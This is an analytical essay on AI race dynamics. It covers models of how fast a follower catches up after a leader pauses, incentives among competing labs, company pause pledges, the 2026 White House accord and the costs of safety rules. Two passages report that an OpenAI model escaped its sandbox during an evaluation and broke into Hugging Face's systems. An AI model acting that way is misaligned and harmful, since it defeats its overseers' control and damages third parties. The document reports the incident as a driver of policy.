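The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was moving at *a* + δ*G*₀, so the raw lead was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This is 1 when there is no diffusion, and it rises as diffusion becomes more important.

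If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, so *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the start. The value of δ is ln(4.9)/12, or about 13 percent of the gap per month. The table shows what happens in this case after the leader stops.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left, in months of the leader's earlier progress | Follower's speed, compared with before the stop |
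|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then calculated the 80 percent that diffusion would have to supply for that judgement to be right. The figure would be 94 percent with a raw lead of four months and 58 percent with a lead of eight months. In the full model, where both sides speed up over time, it is 81 percent for a six-month lead.

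To see how much depends on this share, Gan kept the six-month lead and replaced some of the diffusion with more of the follower's own research.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
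| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 100% | 4.4 months |

The last two rows show why computing power is so important. The stock of computing power doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's stock has as much as the leader had six months ago and can repeat the leader's last six months of work in six months, without any help. A follower with as much computing power as the leader repeats the same work with twice what the leader had then. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this follower works about 1.4 times as fast and catches up in 4.4 months. Its progress doesn't slow as it gets closer.

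The first row probably overstates how long China would need to catch up with the United States. It implies that China's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, which would give China 11 percent. If Chinese developers used their chips as well as American developers do, their own research would run at about a third of the leader's speed (the square root of 11 percent), and the table would put the catch-up time between 7.6 and 9.1 months. That is still longer than the six-month lead, but it would shorten the time available for a pause by three or four months.

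The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time by making its work harder to copy. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion just as the leader stops raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which tighter chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5 months. This is consistent with the table above, where the follower makes up for lost diffusion by doing more of its own research.

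Diffusion in the model is gradual, but a spy who copied a finished AI system could close the whole gap in a day. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so racing ahead could give China the most powerful models soon after the United States builds them. It suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman.

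### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can hold its lead indefinitely if it moves fast enough. Let *v* be its new speed. It adds *v* to the gap each month, while the follower removes *a* + δ*G*, so the gap settles where the two are equal:

*G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ.

The leader stays ahead as long as its speed, *v*, is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Diffusion doesn't raise this minimum safe speed, because it stops when the two are level and so can't carry the follower past the leader.

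In the worked case, the follower's own research is about 20 percent as fast as the leader's was before it slowed down. The leader could cut its speed by almost 80 percent without ever losing first place. In the full model it could cut even more deeply, reducing its research share from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent. If it cut the share to 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

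Staying in front is a weak standard, though, because the leader also needs time to react if something goes wrong. At half its former speed, the leader in the worked case would stay ahead forever, but its catch-up time would gradually fall from 12 months to about 6.8. At the minimum safe speed, its catch-up time would approach zero, so it would still be first but could not pause any further without being overtaken.

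The same equation implies that a leader can gradually recover the lead it loses by taking small steps of the kind Osgood proposed. Suppose the leader in the worked case stops for one month, gets no concession in return and goes back to its old speed. The gap shrinks from 6.0 to about 5.1 months of progress. The follower then has less to copy, so it moves more slowly than the leader and the gap widens. The leader recovers half of the lost lead in about five months. The harm from an unanswered step therefore shrinks after the step ends, whereas the objection to unilateral restraint assumes that it keeps growing.

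A pause also delays the leader by less than its own length, because chips keep arriving. By Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the beginning of the takeoff period postpones its end by only about five months. A one-month pause delays it by about 11 days if taken at the beginning and by nearly four weeks if taken in month 15. This is another reason to take small steps early. But these results depend on companies continuing to buy chips they are not allowed to use for research. Investors might well stop paying for them, a possibility Gan leaves out.

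### What a pause does to the risk

The catch-up time is how long a leader can stop without losing first place. Whether it should stop depends on the total risk, including the risk from the follower's AI. Gan calculates that total under two rules for when the danger ends. Under the first, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes its takeoff period. Under the second, each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes its own takeoff period.

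The table shows the probability of catastrophe under both rules. The two middle columns split the first figure by where the catastrophe starts, and small mismatches in their sums are due to rounding.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Starting with the leader's AI | Starting with the follower's AI | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
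| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does no safety research | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Under the first rule, the 12-month pause reduces the risk from 80 to 29 percent even though the follower never reciprocates. Most of this reduction comes from the extra safety research. During the pause, the leader moves the half of its computing power that it used for capability research into safety, which roughly doubles the speed at which it learns. If the leader gives all the computing power to customers instead, the pause reduces the risk only to 71 percent. In this model, a concession that only stops work therefore reduces risk much less than one that redirects the work to safety.

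Twelve months is also the longest the leader can pause without the follower passing it, and a pause that long uses up its entire lead. When the leader resumes, it pulls ahead again, with twice the research capacity it had when it stopped and no competitor far enough ahead to copy.

Under the second rule, the same pause leaves the risk at 94 percent. The pause reduces the risk from the leader's own takeoff as much as it does under the first rule, but the follower then completes its takeoff with much less safety knowledge, which accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk would be 62 percent, which is one reason to share safety methods.

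In the table, the choice between the rules matters more than anything the leader does. Gan gives a "defensive intervention" as an example of how the first country to finish might end the danger. This could mean forcing the follower to stop, which would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and that looks hard to get against a nuclear power. It could also mean something milder, such as offering the follower a safe system or defending everyone against its unsafe one. If the leader could do none of these, 94 percent would be the better estimate of the risk in Gan's scenario, and restraint by the leader alone would achieve very little. Winning the race would also achieve very little, since racing leaves the risk at 99 percent.

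### Why slowing down late can backfire

Two of the policies in the table make the leader's own AI safer but the world less safe. One sets a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, and the other sets a minimum age for the models developers can use to help with AI research, which slows the feedback from better AI to faster research. Without a follower, the ceiling would reduce the risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the age rule would reduce it to 68 percent. If a follower is racing and the danger ends when the first country finishes, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the age rule raises it to 87 percent.

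This happens because both policies have little effect while AI is relatively weak and a large effect late in the takeoff, when progress is fastest and the danger is highest. The leader then spends a long time at a high level of capability, and diffusion brings the follower up to almost the same level. As a result, two countries have extremely capable AI, and one of them knows much less about controlling it. A pause at the beginning also lets the follower catch up, but while AI is much less dangerous, and the leader is far ahead again by the time the danger peaks.

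The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite. It puts the most weight on slowing down late, because the risk of going too fast is greater then and because smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves out the second reason because it assumes a month of safety research is worth the same at every level of capability. If better AI made that research much more productive, time late in the takeoff period would be worth more and Gan's ranking could change. The group accepts part of Gan's point, saying that the extra time may be better spent at lower levels of capability when protection against theft and distillation is weak.

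Late slowdowns also look less harmful if the danger lasts until both countries finish. The ceiling then leaves the risk at 99 percent, the same as in a race, and the rule about older models lowers it to 97 percent. So the finding that late slowdowns increase the risk depends on assuming that the leader can end the follower's danger by finishing first.

### What survives a change of assumptions

The most secure result is that a leader that stops has more time before it is overtaken than its raw lead. This requires only that some of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and that this source weakens as the gap closes. It doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe or the length of the takeoff period. The result for the minimum safe speed is about equally secure. Both results can hold even if the extra time is short, and with 41 percent diffusion it is less than two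 months.

The benefits of a pause are more sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the risk from a full race rises to 87 percent, and the best single pause reduces it to 49 percent. That pause now starts almost 15 months in, instead of on the first day. A slower takeoff is quite possible. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period range from nine to 18 months, but the slowest tenth of outcomes take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the risk from a full race is only 28 percent, so a pause can reduce it by much less.

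Gan also assumes that the follower races at the same intensity whatever the leader does. A real government that saw its rival stop might spend more on catching up, and so catch up sooner. It might instead slow down too, as the AI Futures Project thinks China could, because it also wants AI to be safe. GRIT is meant to bring about that second response, so a model that rules it out understates what a concession could achieve. The AI Futures Project also thinks the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. That would work only if the United States noticed in time, which is harder during an agreement if one side advances in secret.

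The most useful missing measurement is how fast Chinese developers would improve without American models to learn from. Benchmark scores can't isolate this because they combine homegrown and derived progress. The division between the two that tilmanr and Schaeffer propose doesn't quite match Gan's. They count smuggled chips as US-derived, but in Gan's model the chips would speed up the follower's own research, and that speedup wouldn't fade as the gap closed.

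The American measures of November 2026 may provide a rough test. If Chinese progress slows sharply, the cause will be hard to identify because safeguards against distillation improved and chip limits tightened at about the same time. Steady progress would be easier to interpret. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace through 2027 with less access to distillation and chips, their own research must be stronger than Gan assumed, and the United States could not count on a full year to pause.

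## What one company's restraint achieves

The follower in Gan's two-country model was a foreign state about six months behind, but a company that slows down alone has closer rivals. Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, while their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. He therefore calls even a six-week delay "substantial", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Customers can also switch to whichever model is best. A company can therefore lose its lead faster than a country can, but it can also win customers back with a better model.

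The American companies also share a government that could bind them all. They can't safely agree on a pace among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his September essay, Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he wants an antitrust waiver.

### Three labs and a shared danger

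In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three identical American labs into the takeoff model from the previous section. Each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it until the end, while its safety share stays fixed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, half of the industry's value is a prize for commercial leadership, and the labs split the other half equally.

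Finishing sooner raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, though the first to finish can still lose. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

Each lab therefore bears about a third of the loss that its own speed makes more likely, and keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner. To see what this does to its choices, let *V* be the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period) if all three labs arrive a month later. When one lab delays alone, the hazard falls by only *V*/3. The lab gives up 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because money that comes later is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. It accepts the delay only if

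*V*/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or *V* ≥ 8.25%.

Gan rounds this to 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so the hazard falls by the full *V* and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The rule is worth having whenever *V* is at least 0.25 percent. Racing labs turn down any delay whose benefit is between 0.25 and 8.3 percent, although all three would gain from taking it together.

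For *N* labs, the condition is *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize rewards a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With the same technology and prize, two labs would need a 5.0 percent reduction and four would need 10.6 percent.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
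| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 6 percent risk in the last row comes from a rule that almost stops capability research and extends the takeoff period to nearly six years. A government might well refuse to go that far, and with only a year's delay the risk would still be close to 50 percent.

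The 8.3 percent comes from a model in which Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make that their best choice, so the model can't establish that competition is why labs move as fast as they do. It does show that impatience and shared danger alone would not make them move that fast. Without a prize for speed, the same labs would spend only 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent.

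### When one lab nearly stops

Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three use that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
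| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A lab that nearly stops lowers the risk from 75 to 57 percent, a large reduction for one company. Most of the drop comes from the lab itself, which was contributing a third of the danger and now contributes very little. That alone would lower the risk to about 61 percent, even if its rivals ignored it. The other four points come from the rivals, who cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. With one competitor almost out of the race, each rival already has a nearly even chance of the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from speed.

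Rivals need not respond this way. Gan shows that if the prize were a smaller part of each lab's value, a modest slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up. At his chosen settings, they don't respond to a very small one. This is discouraging for GRIT, which opens with very small steps, but the model is a poor test of it because labs in the model set their research share only once. They can't make a concession, wait for a response and then make a larger one.

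A lab would hesitate to slow down because it alone would be worse off. By Gan's formula, if one lab nearly stops, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, so the industry's total rises substantially.

A real leader's restraint might achieve more than the table suggests. The labs in Gan's model are identical, but a company with the strongest models probably accounts for more than an equal share of the danger. If it accounted for half, nearly stopping would reduce the risk to about 50 percent even if rivals didn't respond. This effect would shrink as rivals caught up.

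A short delay reduces a company's chance of winning far less than a near stop does. If the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November postponed its arrival by the full six weeks, its chance of winning the prize against two level rivals would fall from 33 to 31 percent. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. The rise is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

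### Lower danger and open findings

The gap between racing and a common rule narrows if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25 percent instead of 75, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction a common rule would require. The rule then lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and shared danger would push labs beyond a 50 percent research share. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover more than a full-speed takeoff, so the risk in Gan's scenario should be higher, but his figures deserve little weight if it is not.

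Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule without anyone imposing it. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs at once, so each would take account of all the danger its work added.

Real publication falls short of this. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to race again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this model, can also read the findings. In the two-country model, the leader could pause for longer when its work was harder to copy. A policy that eased the race among American companies could therefore let China catch up with the United States sooner.

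### What companies have promised

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it made a promise that looked like unilateral restraint. It said the policy could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, and the promise did not depend on what competitors did. By October 2024, the policy included a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

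Anthropic withdrew the general promise in February 2026, arguing in its revised policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to Osgood's condition that the side that makes the first concession should have something to spare.

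Other companies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

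In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, reversed the condition, saying it would expect Anthropic to slow down if other developers verifiably did. Compared with the escape clauses, this gives rivals a reason to hold back, because their restraint would bring a response. But if every company adopted the same position, even sincerely, none would slow down, because each would be waiting for the others, and GRIT is meant to end this kind of waiting.

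Some companies have since slowed down without waiting for others. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training and evaluating its strongest models in September, and said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

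Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. This reassignment may matter more than the delay. In Gan's two-country model, a pause reduced risk mainly because the leader put the freed resources into safety research.

Anthropic is willing to adopt alone about a fifth of the delay that Amodei proposes for all developers. He suggests that they wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. Amodei also wants a law that would block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up, which resembles Anthropic's old promise applied to all companies.

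Amodei also makes a new promise in the essay, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what competitors do, but it sets no measurable threshold, and the company alone would decide when the condition was met.

Amodei also describes a way for one company's restraint to spread, which Gan's model leaves out. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It could spread practices that require little sacrifice, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators on the day Amodei made it. It is less likely to spread a slowdown, because slowing down may make a company less attractive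 to researchers who want to work on the strongest models.

Amodei admits that being in front gives Anthropic more influence but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading a race to superintelligence as well as one in safety, and considers its standards "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example is less powerful from there.

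### Two agreements without a speed limit

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It starts from the problem Gan models, the intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

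The statement started with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), Amodei signed too, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against the statement the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

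The statement calls for mechanisms for slowing AI development, but it doesn't say when to use them, and nobody who signed it promised to slow down. That is a reasonable first step if the obstacle is that companies can't verify each other's restraint, but it doesn't change their incentive to race. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

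The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
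4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, and its text says only that writing the four layers into law might make sense later. It doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

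Gan uses his model to estimate how much such an accord could achieve. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, raising their research shares from 50 to 75 percent. The same safety share with a common limit on speed would cut the risk to 4 percent. These figures assume a very large increase in safety spending, which the accord doesn't require, but they leave out the possibility that an auditor finds a specific fault in time to prevent a disaster.

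### A lone pause as an alarm

Anthropic objected in June that a lone pause would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. Supporters of a lone pause can reply that it might. A government may discount warnings from a company that is still training its next model, but it would find it harder to ignore one that knew the technology well and stopped despite having a great deal to lose.

In Gan's figures, the risk is 57 percent if one lab nearly stops, and about 6 percent if the government then imposes the strictest common rule. If the pause also served as an alarm that raised the chance of such a rule by *q*, it would reduce the risk by another 51*q* percentage points. With *q* at about 35 percent, the alarm would reduce the risk as much as the pause itself, which lowers it by 18 points.

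A short delay does little by itself, so nearly all of its value would have to come from the alarm. Each percentage point the alarm added to the chance of the strictest rule would reduce the overall risk by about 0.7 points. If the government would accept only a year's delay, the reduction would be about 0.3 points. Either reduction could justify a delay that slightly lowers the company's chance of leading.

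The events of 2026 are a rough test, and they suggest that accidents alarm people more than pauses do. In July an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees' statement came about a week later, before Heath reported OpenAI's pause. In September Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and the accord followed within three weeks. The pause may have helped, but people were already alarmed, and the government's response did not limit the speed of development. White found policymakers divided after Amodei's essay, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

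Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer case because no accident prompted it, though that also makes it a weaker warning. The company said it had no credible concern that an incident had occurred, and it plans to resume when it is satisfied with its own progress, whatever governments do. But Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as evidence that he believed in the legislation he was proposing. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were already building in Washington, so even if Congress acts in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the delay contributed.

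A lone pause is at least harder to dismiss as self-serving than an essay calling for a slower race. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. A limit on everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. According to Huxiu, some critics of the July statement suspected instead that former leaders wanted new rules because they had fallen behind. A company that stops alone gives up its own position, so neither suspicion fits it well.

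The alarm also has to prompt government action before the company's lead runs out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who needs a whole day to say hello. Companies negotiated a voluntary accord in weeks, but a binding law usually takes much longer, and a company only a few months ahead of its rivals will soon lose its lead if it pauses. A government that had already drafted a common rule could act much sooner, which is a good reason to prepare one before any company pauses.

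## Concessions that cost little capability

A company that pauses alone may fall behind within months, but many proposed concessions would not slow training. Some of these still put the leader at a greater disadvantage than they appear to, because a step that takes no time away from research can reveal secrets or limit the leader's options later.

### Lead, secrets and options

A concession can mean giving up months of lead, secrets or future options. Lead is the easiest of these to measure. The best unit is catch-up time, because that is how long the leader could stop if something went wrong.

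Disclosing technical secrets also loses a developer months, because it speeds up diffusion. With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, Gan calculates that a 10 percent change in the rate of diffusion changes the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. By the same formula, doubling the rate would cut the catch-up time to about eight months. The effect of disclosing where a developer keeps its models and how it guards them is harder to estimate. That information may never speed up a rival's research, but it could help the rival steal a finished model, which would end the lead in a day.

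A leader loses options when it takes a step it can't undo, such as publishing a method. Giving an inspector access keeps more options open, because the leader can withdraw that access later. Racing also closes off options. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they are to reverse, and rates creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and no known method would let one government prove to another that it had deleted them all. An estimate of what a leader gives up by making a concession should therefore subtract the value of the options the concession keeps open.

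### Safety work that customers pay for

If the leader in Gan's two-country model raises safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent and takes the extra from customers, who normally get 45 percent, capability research still gets half. Each new level of capability therefore arrives on the same date as before. The leader's catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months, the same minimum as in a full-speed race.

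Meanwhile the leader learns about safety 1.6 times as fast. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × √5. If the danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff period, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 57 percent. The part from the leader's AI falls from 67 to 41 percent, while the part from the follower's rises from 13 to 16 percent, because the leader's AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe first, which leaves more time for the follower's to cause one.

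If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes, the risk is 99 percent with or without the extra safety work, because none of what the leader learns reaches the follower.

In the model, this concession does not reduce the lead, but customers lose 44 percent of the computing power they would have had. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) examines a smaller sacrifice by a single lab with no follower. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early in the period, its risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent on a more optimistic starting estimate. Early work is more effective because it protects every later model, and customers miss the computing power less while models are weaker.

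In the same paper, Gan considers whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays everything that a finished AI would do for customers, so taking it from customers usually does less harm if they can use the freed computing power afterwards. The reverse is true once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of the total. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That leaves customers at most 27 percent, and taking 20 percentage points for safety from them would remove about three quarters of their share. Based on those accounts, Gan finds that some should come from research too. That would shorten the lab's lead by months, so a lab might have to choose between keeping its lead and keeping its customers.

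Lost revenue could also mean fewer chips. Gan's equations imply that the leader would finish about 18 days later if it had 10 percent fewer chips throughout the takeoff period. A company acting alone could lose much more than 10 percent of its revenue to competitors, but a rule covering every American developer would avoid this problem.

A rival would have trouble checking whether a lab had kept a promise to spend computing power on safety research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but safety research and capability research look much the same from outside.

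### What current safety demands would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety measures under discussion would set the United States back by 1 or 2 percent in its AI race with China. He puts the annual budgets of METR and of Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People who work in AI labs told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would be a larger burden than the tests themselves, and suggested raising the figure tenfold, to 1 percent. The next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent. An American advantage of ten to one in computing power would then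 shrink to about 9.8 to one.

Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, adding 2 percent to the cost of training gives up roughly three to six days of lead.

| Added cost of training | Advantage left, from 10 to 1 | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |

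The lower rows correspond to a worry Alexander raises in the same essay, that the estimate might be off by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such rules.

The multiplier of ten is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a few unnamed people and combines delay with money, although the two affect a race differently. A rule that made a developer wait a month before training its next model would shorten its lead by a month and add almost nothing to the training bill. A month's wait before release would shorten the lead much less, because the developer could keep using the new model for its own research. The estimate is therefore reliable for published policies, whistleblower protection and tests that run alongside development, but it is little help in judging the waiting periods and speed limits that Amodei has since proposed.

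The comparison with chip exports is more robust. Alexander cites a calculation that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage to about 2:1. By the same conversion, a drop from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, roughly 80 times as much as the 2 percent would. Even if the estimate were far off, safety rules would shorten the lead much less than chip sales.

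Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. In Gan's worked case, a 3 percent cut in diffusion would add about five days to the catch-up time, enough to offset most of Alexander's 2 percent.

### Sharing safety research

The table shows how much difference sharing makes in Gan's model when the danger lasts until both countries have finished.

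| What the leader does | Follower learns at half the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower also adopts half of what the leader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Cuts capability research to 7.7% and raises safety to 25% | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In this model, if a leader shares its safety methods during a full-speed race, the risk falls by only five percentage points, because neither side has time to learn much. Combined with a 12-month pause, sharing lowers the risk by 47 points. So sharing, which gives up little capability, helps most alongside a concession that gives up much more.

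Under Gan's assumption that safety knowledge doesn't speed up capability research, sharing it doesn't shrink the leader's lead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a counterexample because it helps stop models from assisting with harmful requests and also makes them much more useful. If sharing safety methods raised diffusion by 10 percent, rivals would catch up about 0.6 months sooner, and the leader could never take the methods back. Another worry is that a hostile government could do more with an AI that reliably obeyed it.

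The leader in an AI race can choose which safety research to share. A test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its developers helps a rival's capabilities less than a training method that makes the model more obedient. Accident reports may help even less, since they describe what went wrong, not how to build a better model. Sharing hurts the leader mainly by revealing secrets, and methods differ enough in what they reveal that a publication policy needs narrower categories than "safety research".

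### Disclosure and outside assessors

Barnett proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their internal AI systems can do. This would help each government judge how close the other was to building something dangerous, and would help prepare for later inspections. Under GRIT, the leader could share its list of data centres first and invite the other country to do the same.

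The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants AI companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research, including how they divide their computing power and how often people check the AI's work. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand most general measurements of AI progress, so publishing them is unlikely to change who is ahead. It would have companies withhold details of new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet have. Judging by its redactions from METR's November assessment, Anthropic seems to disagree about what to withhold. Outsiders can't tell which of them is right about the redacted findings.

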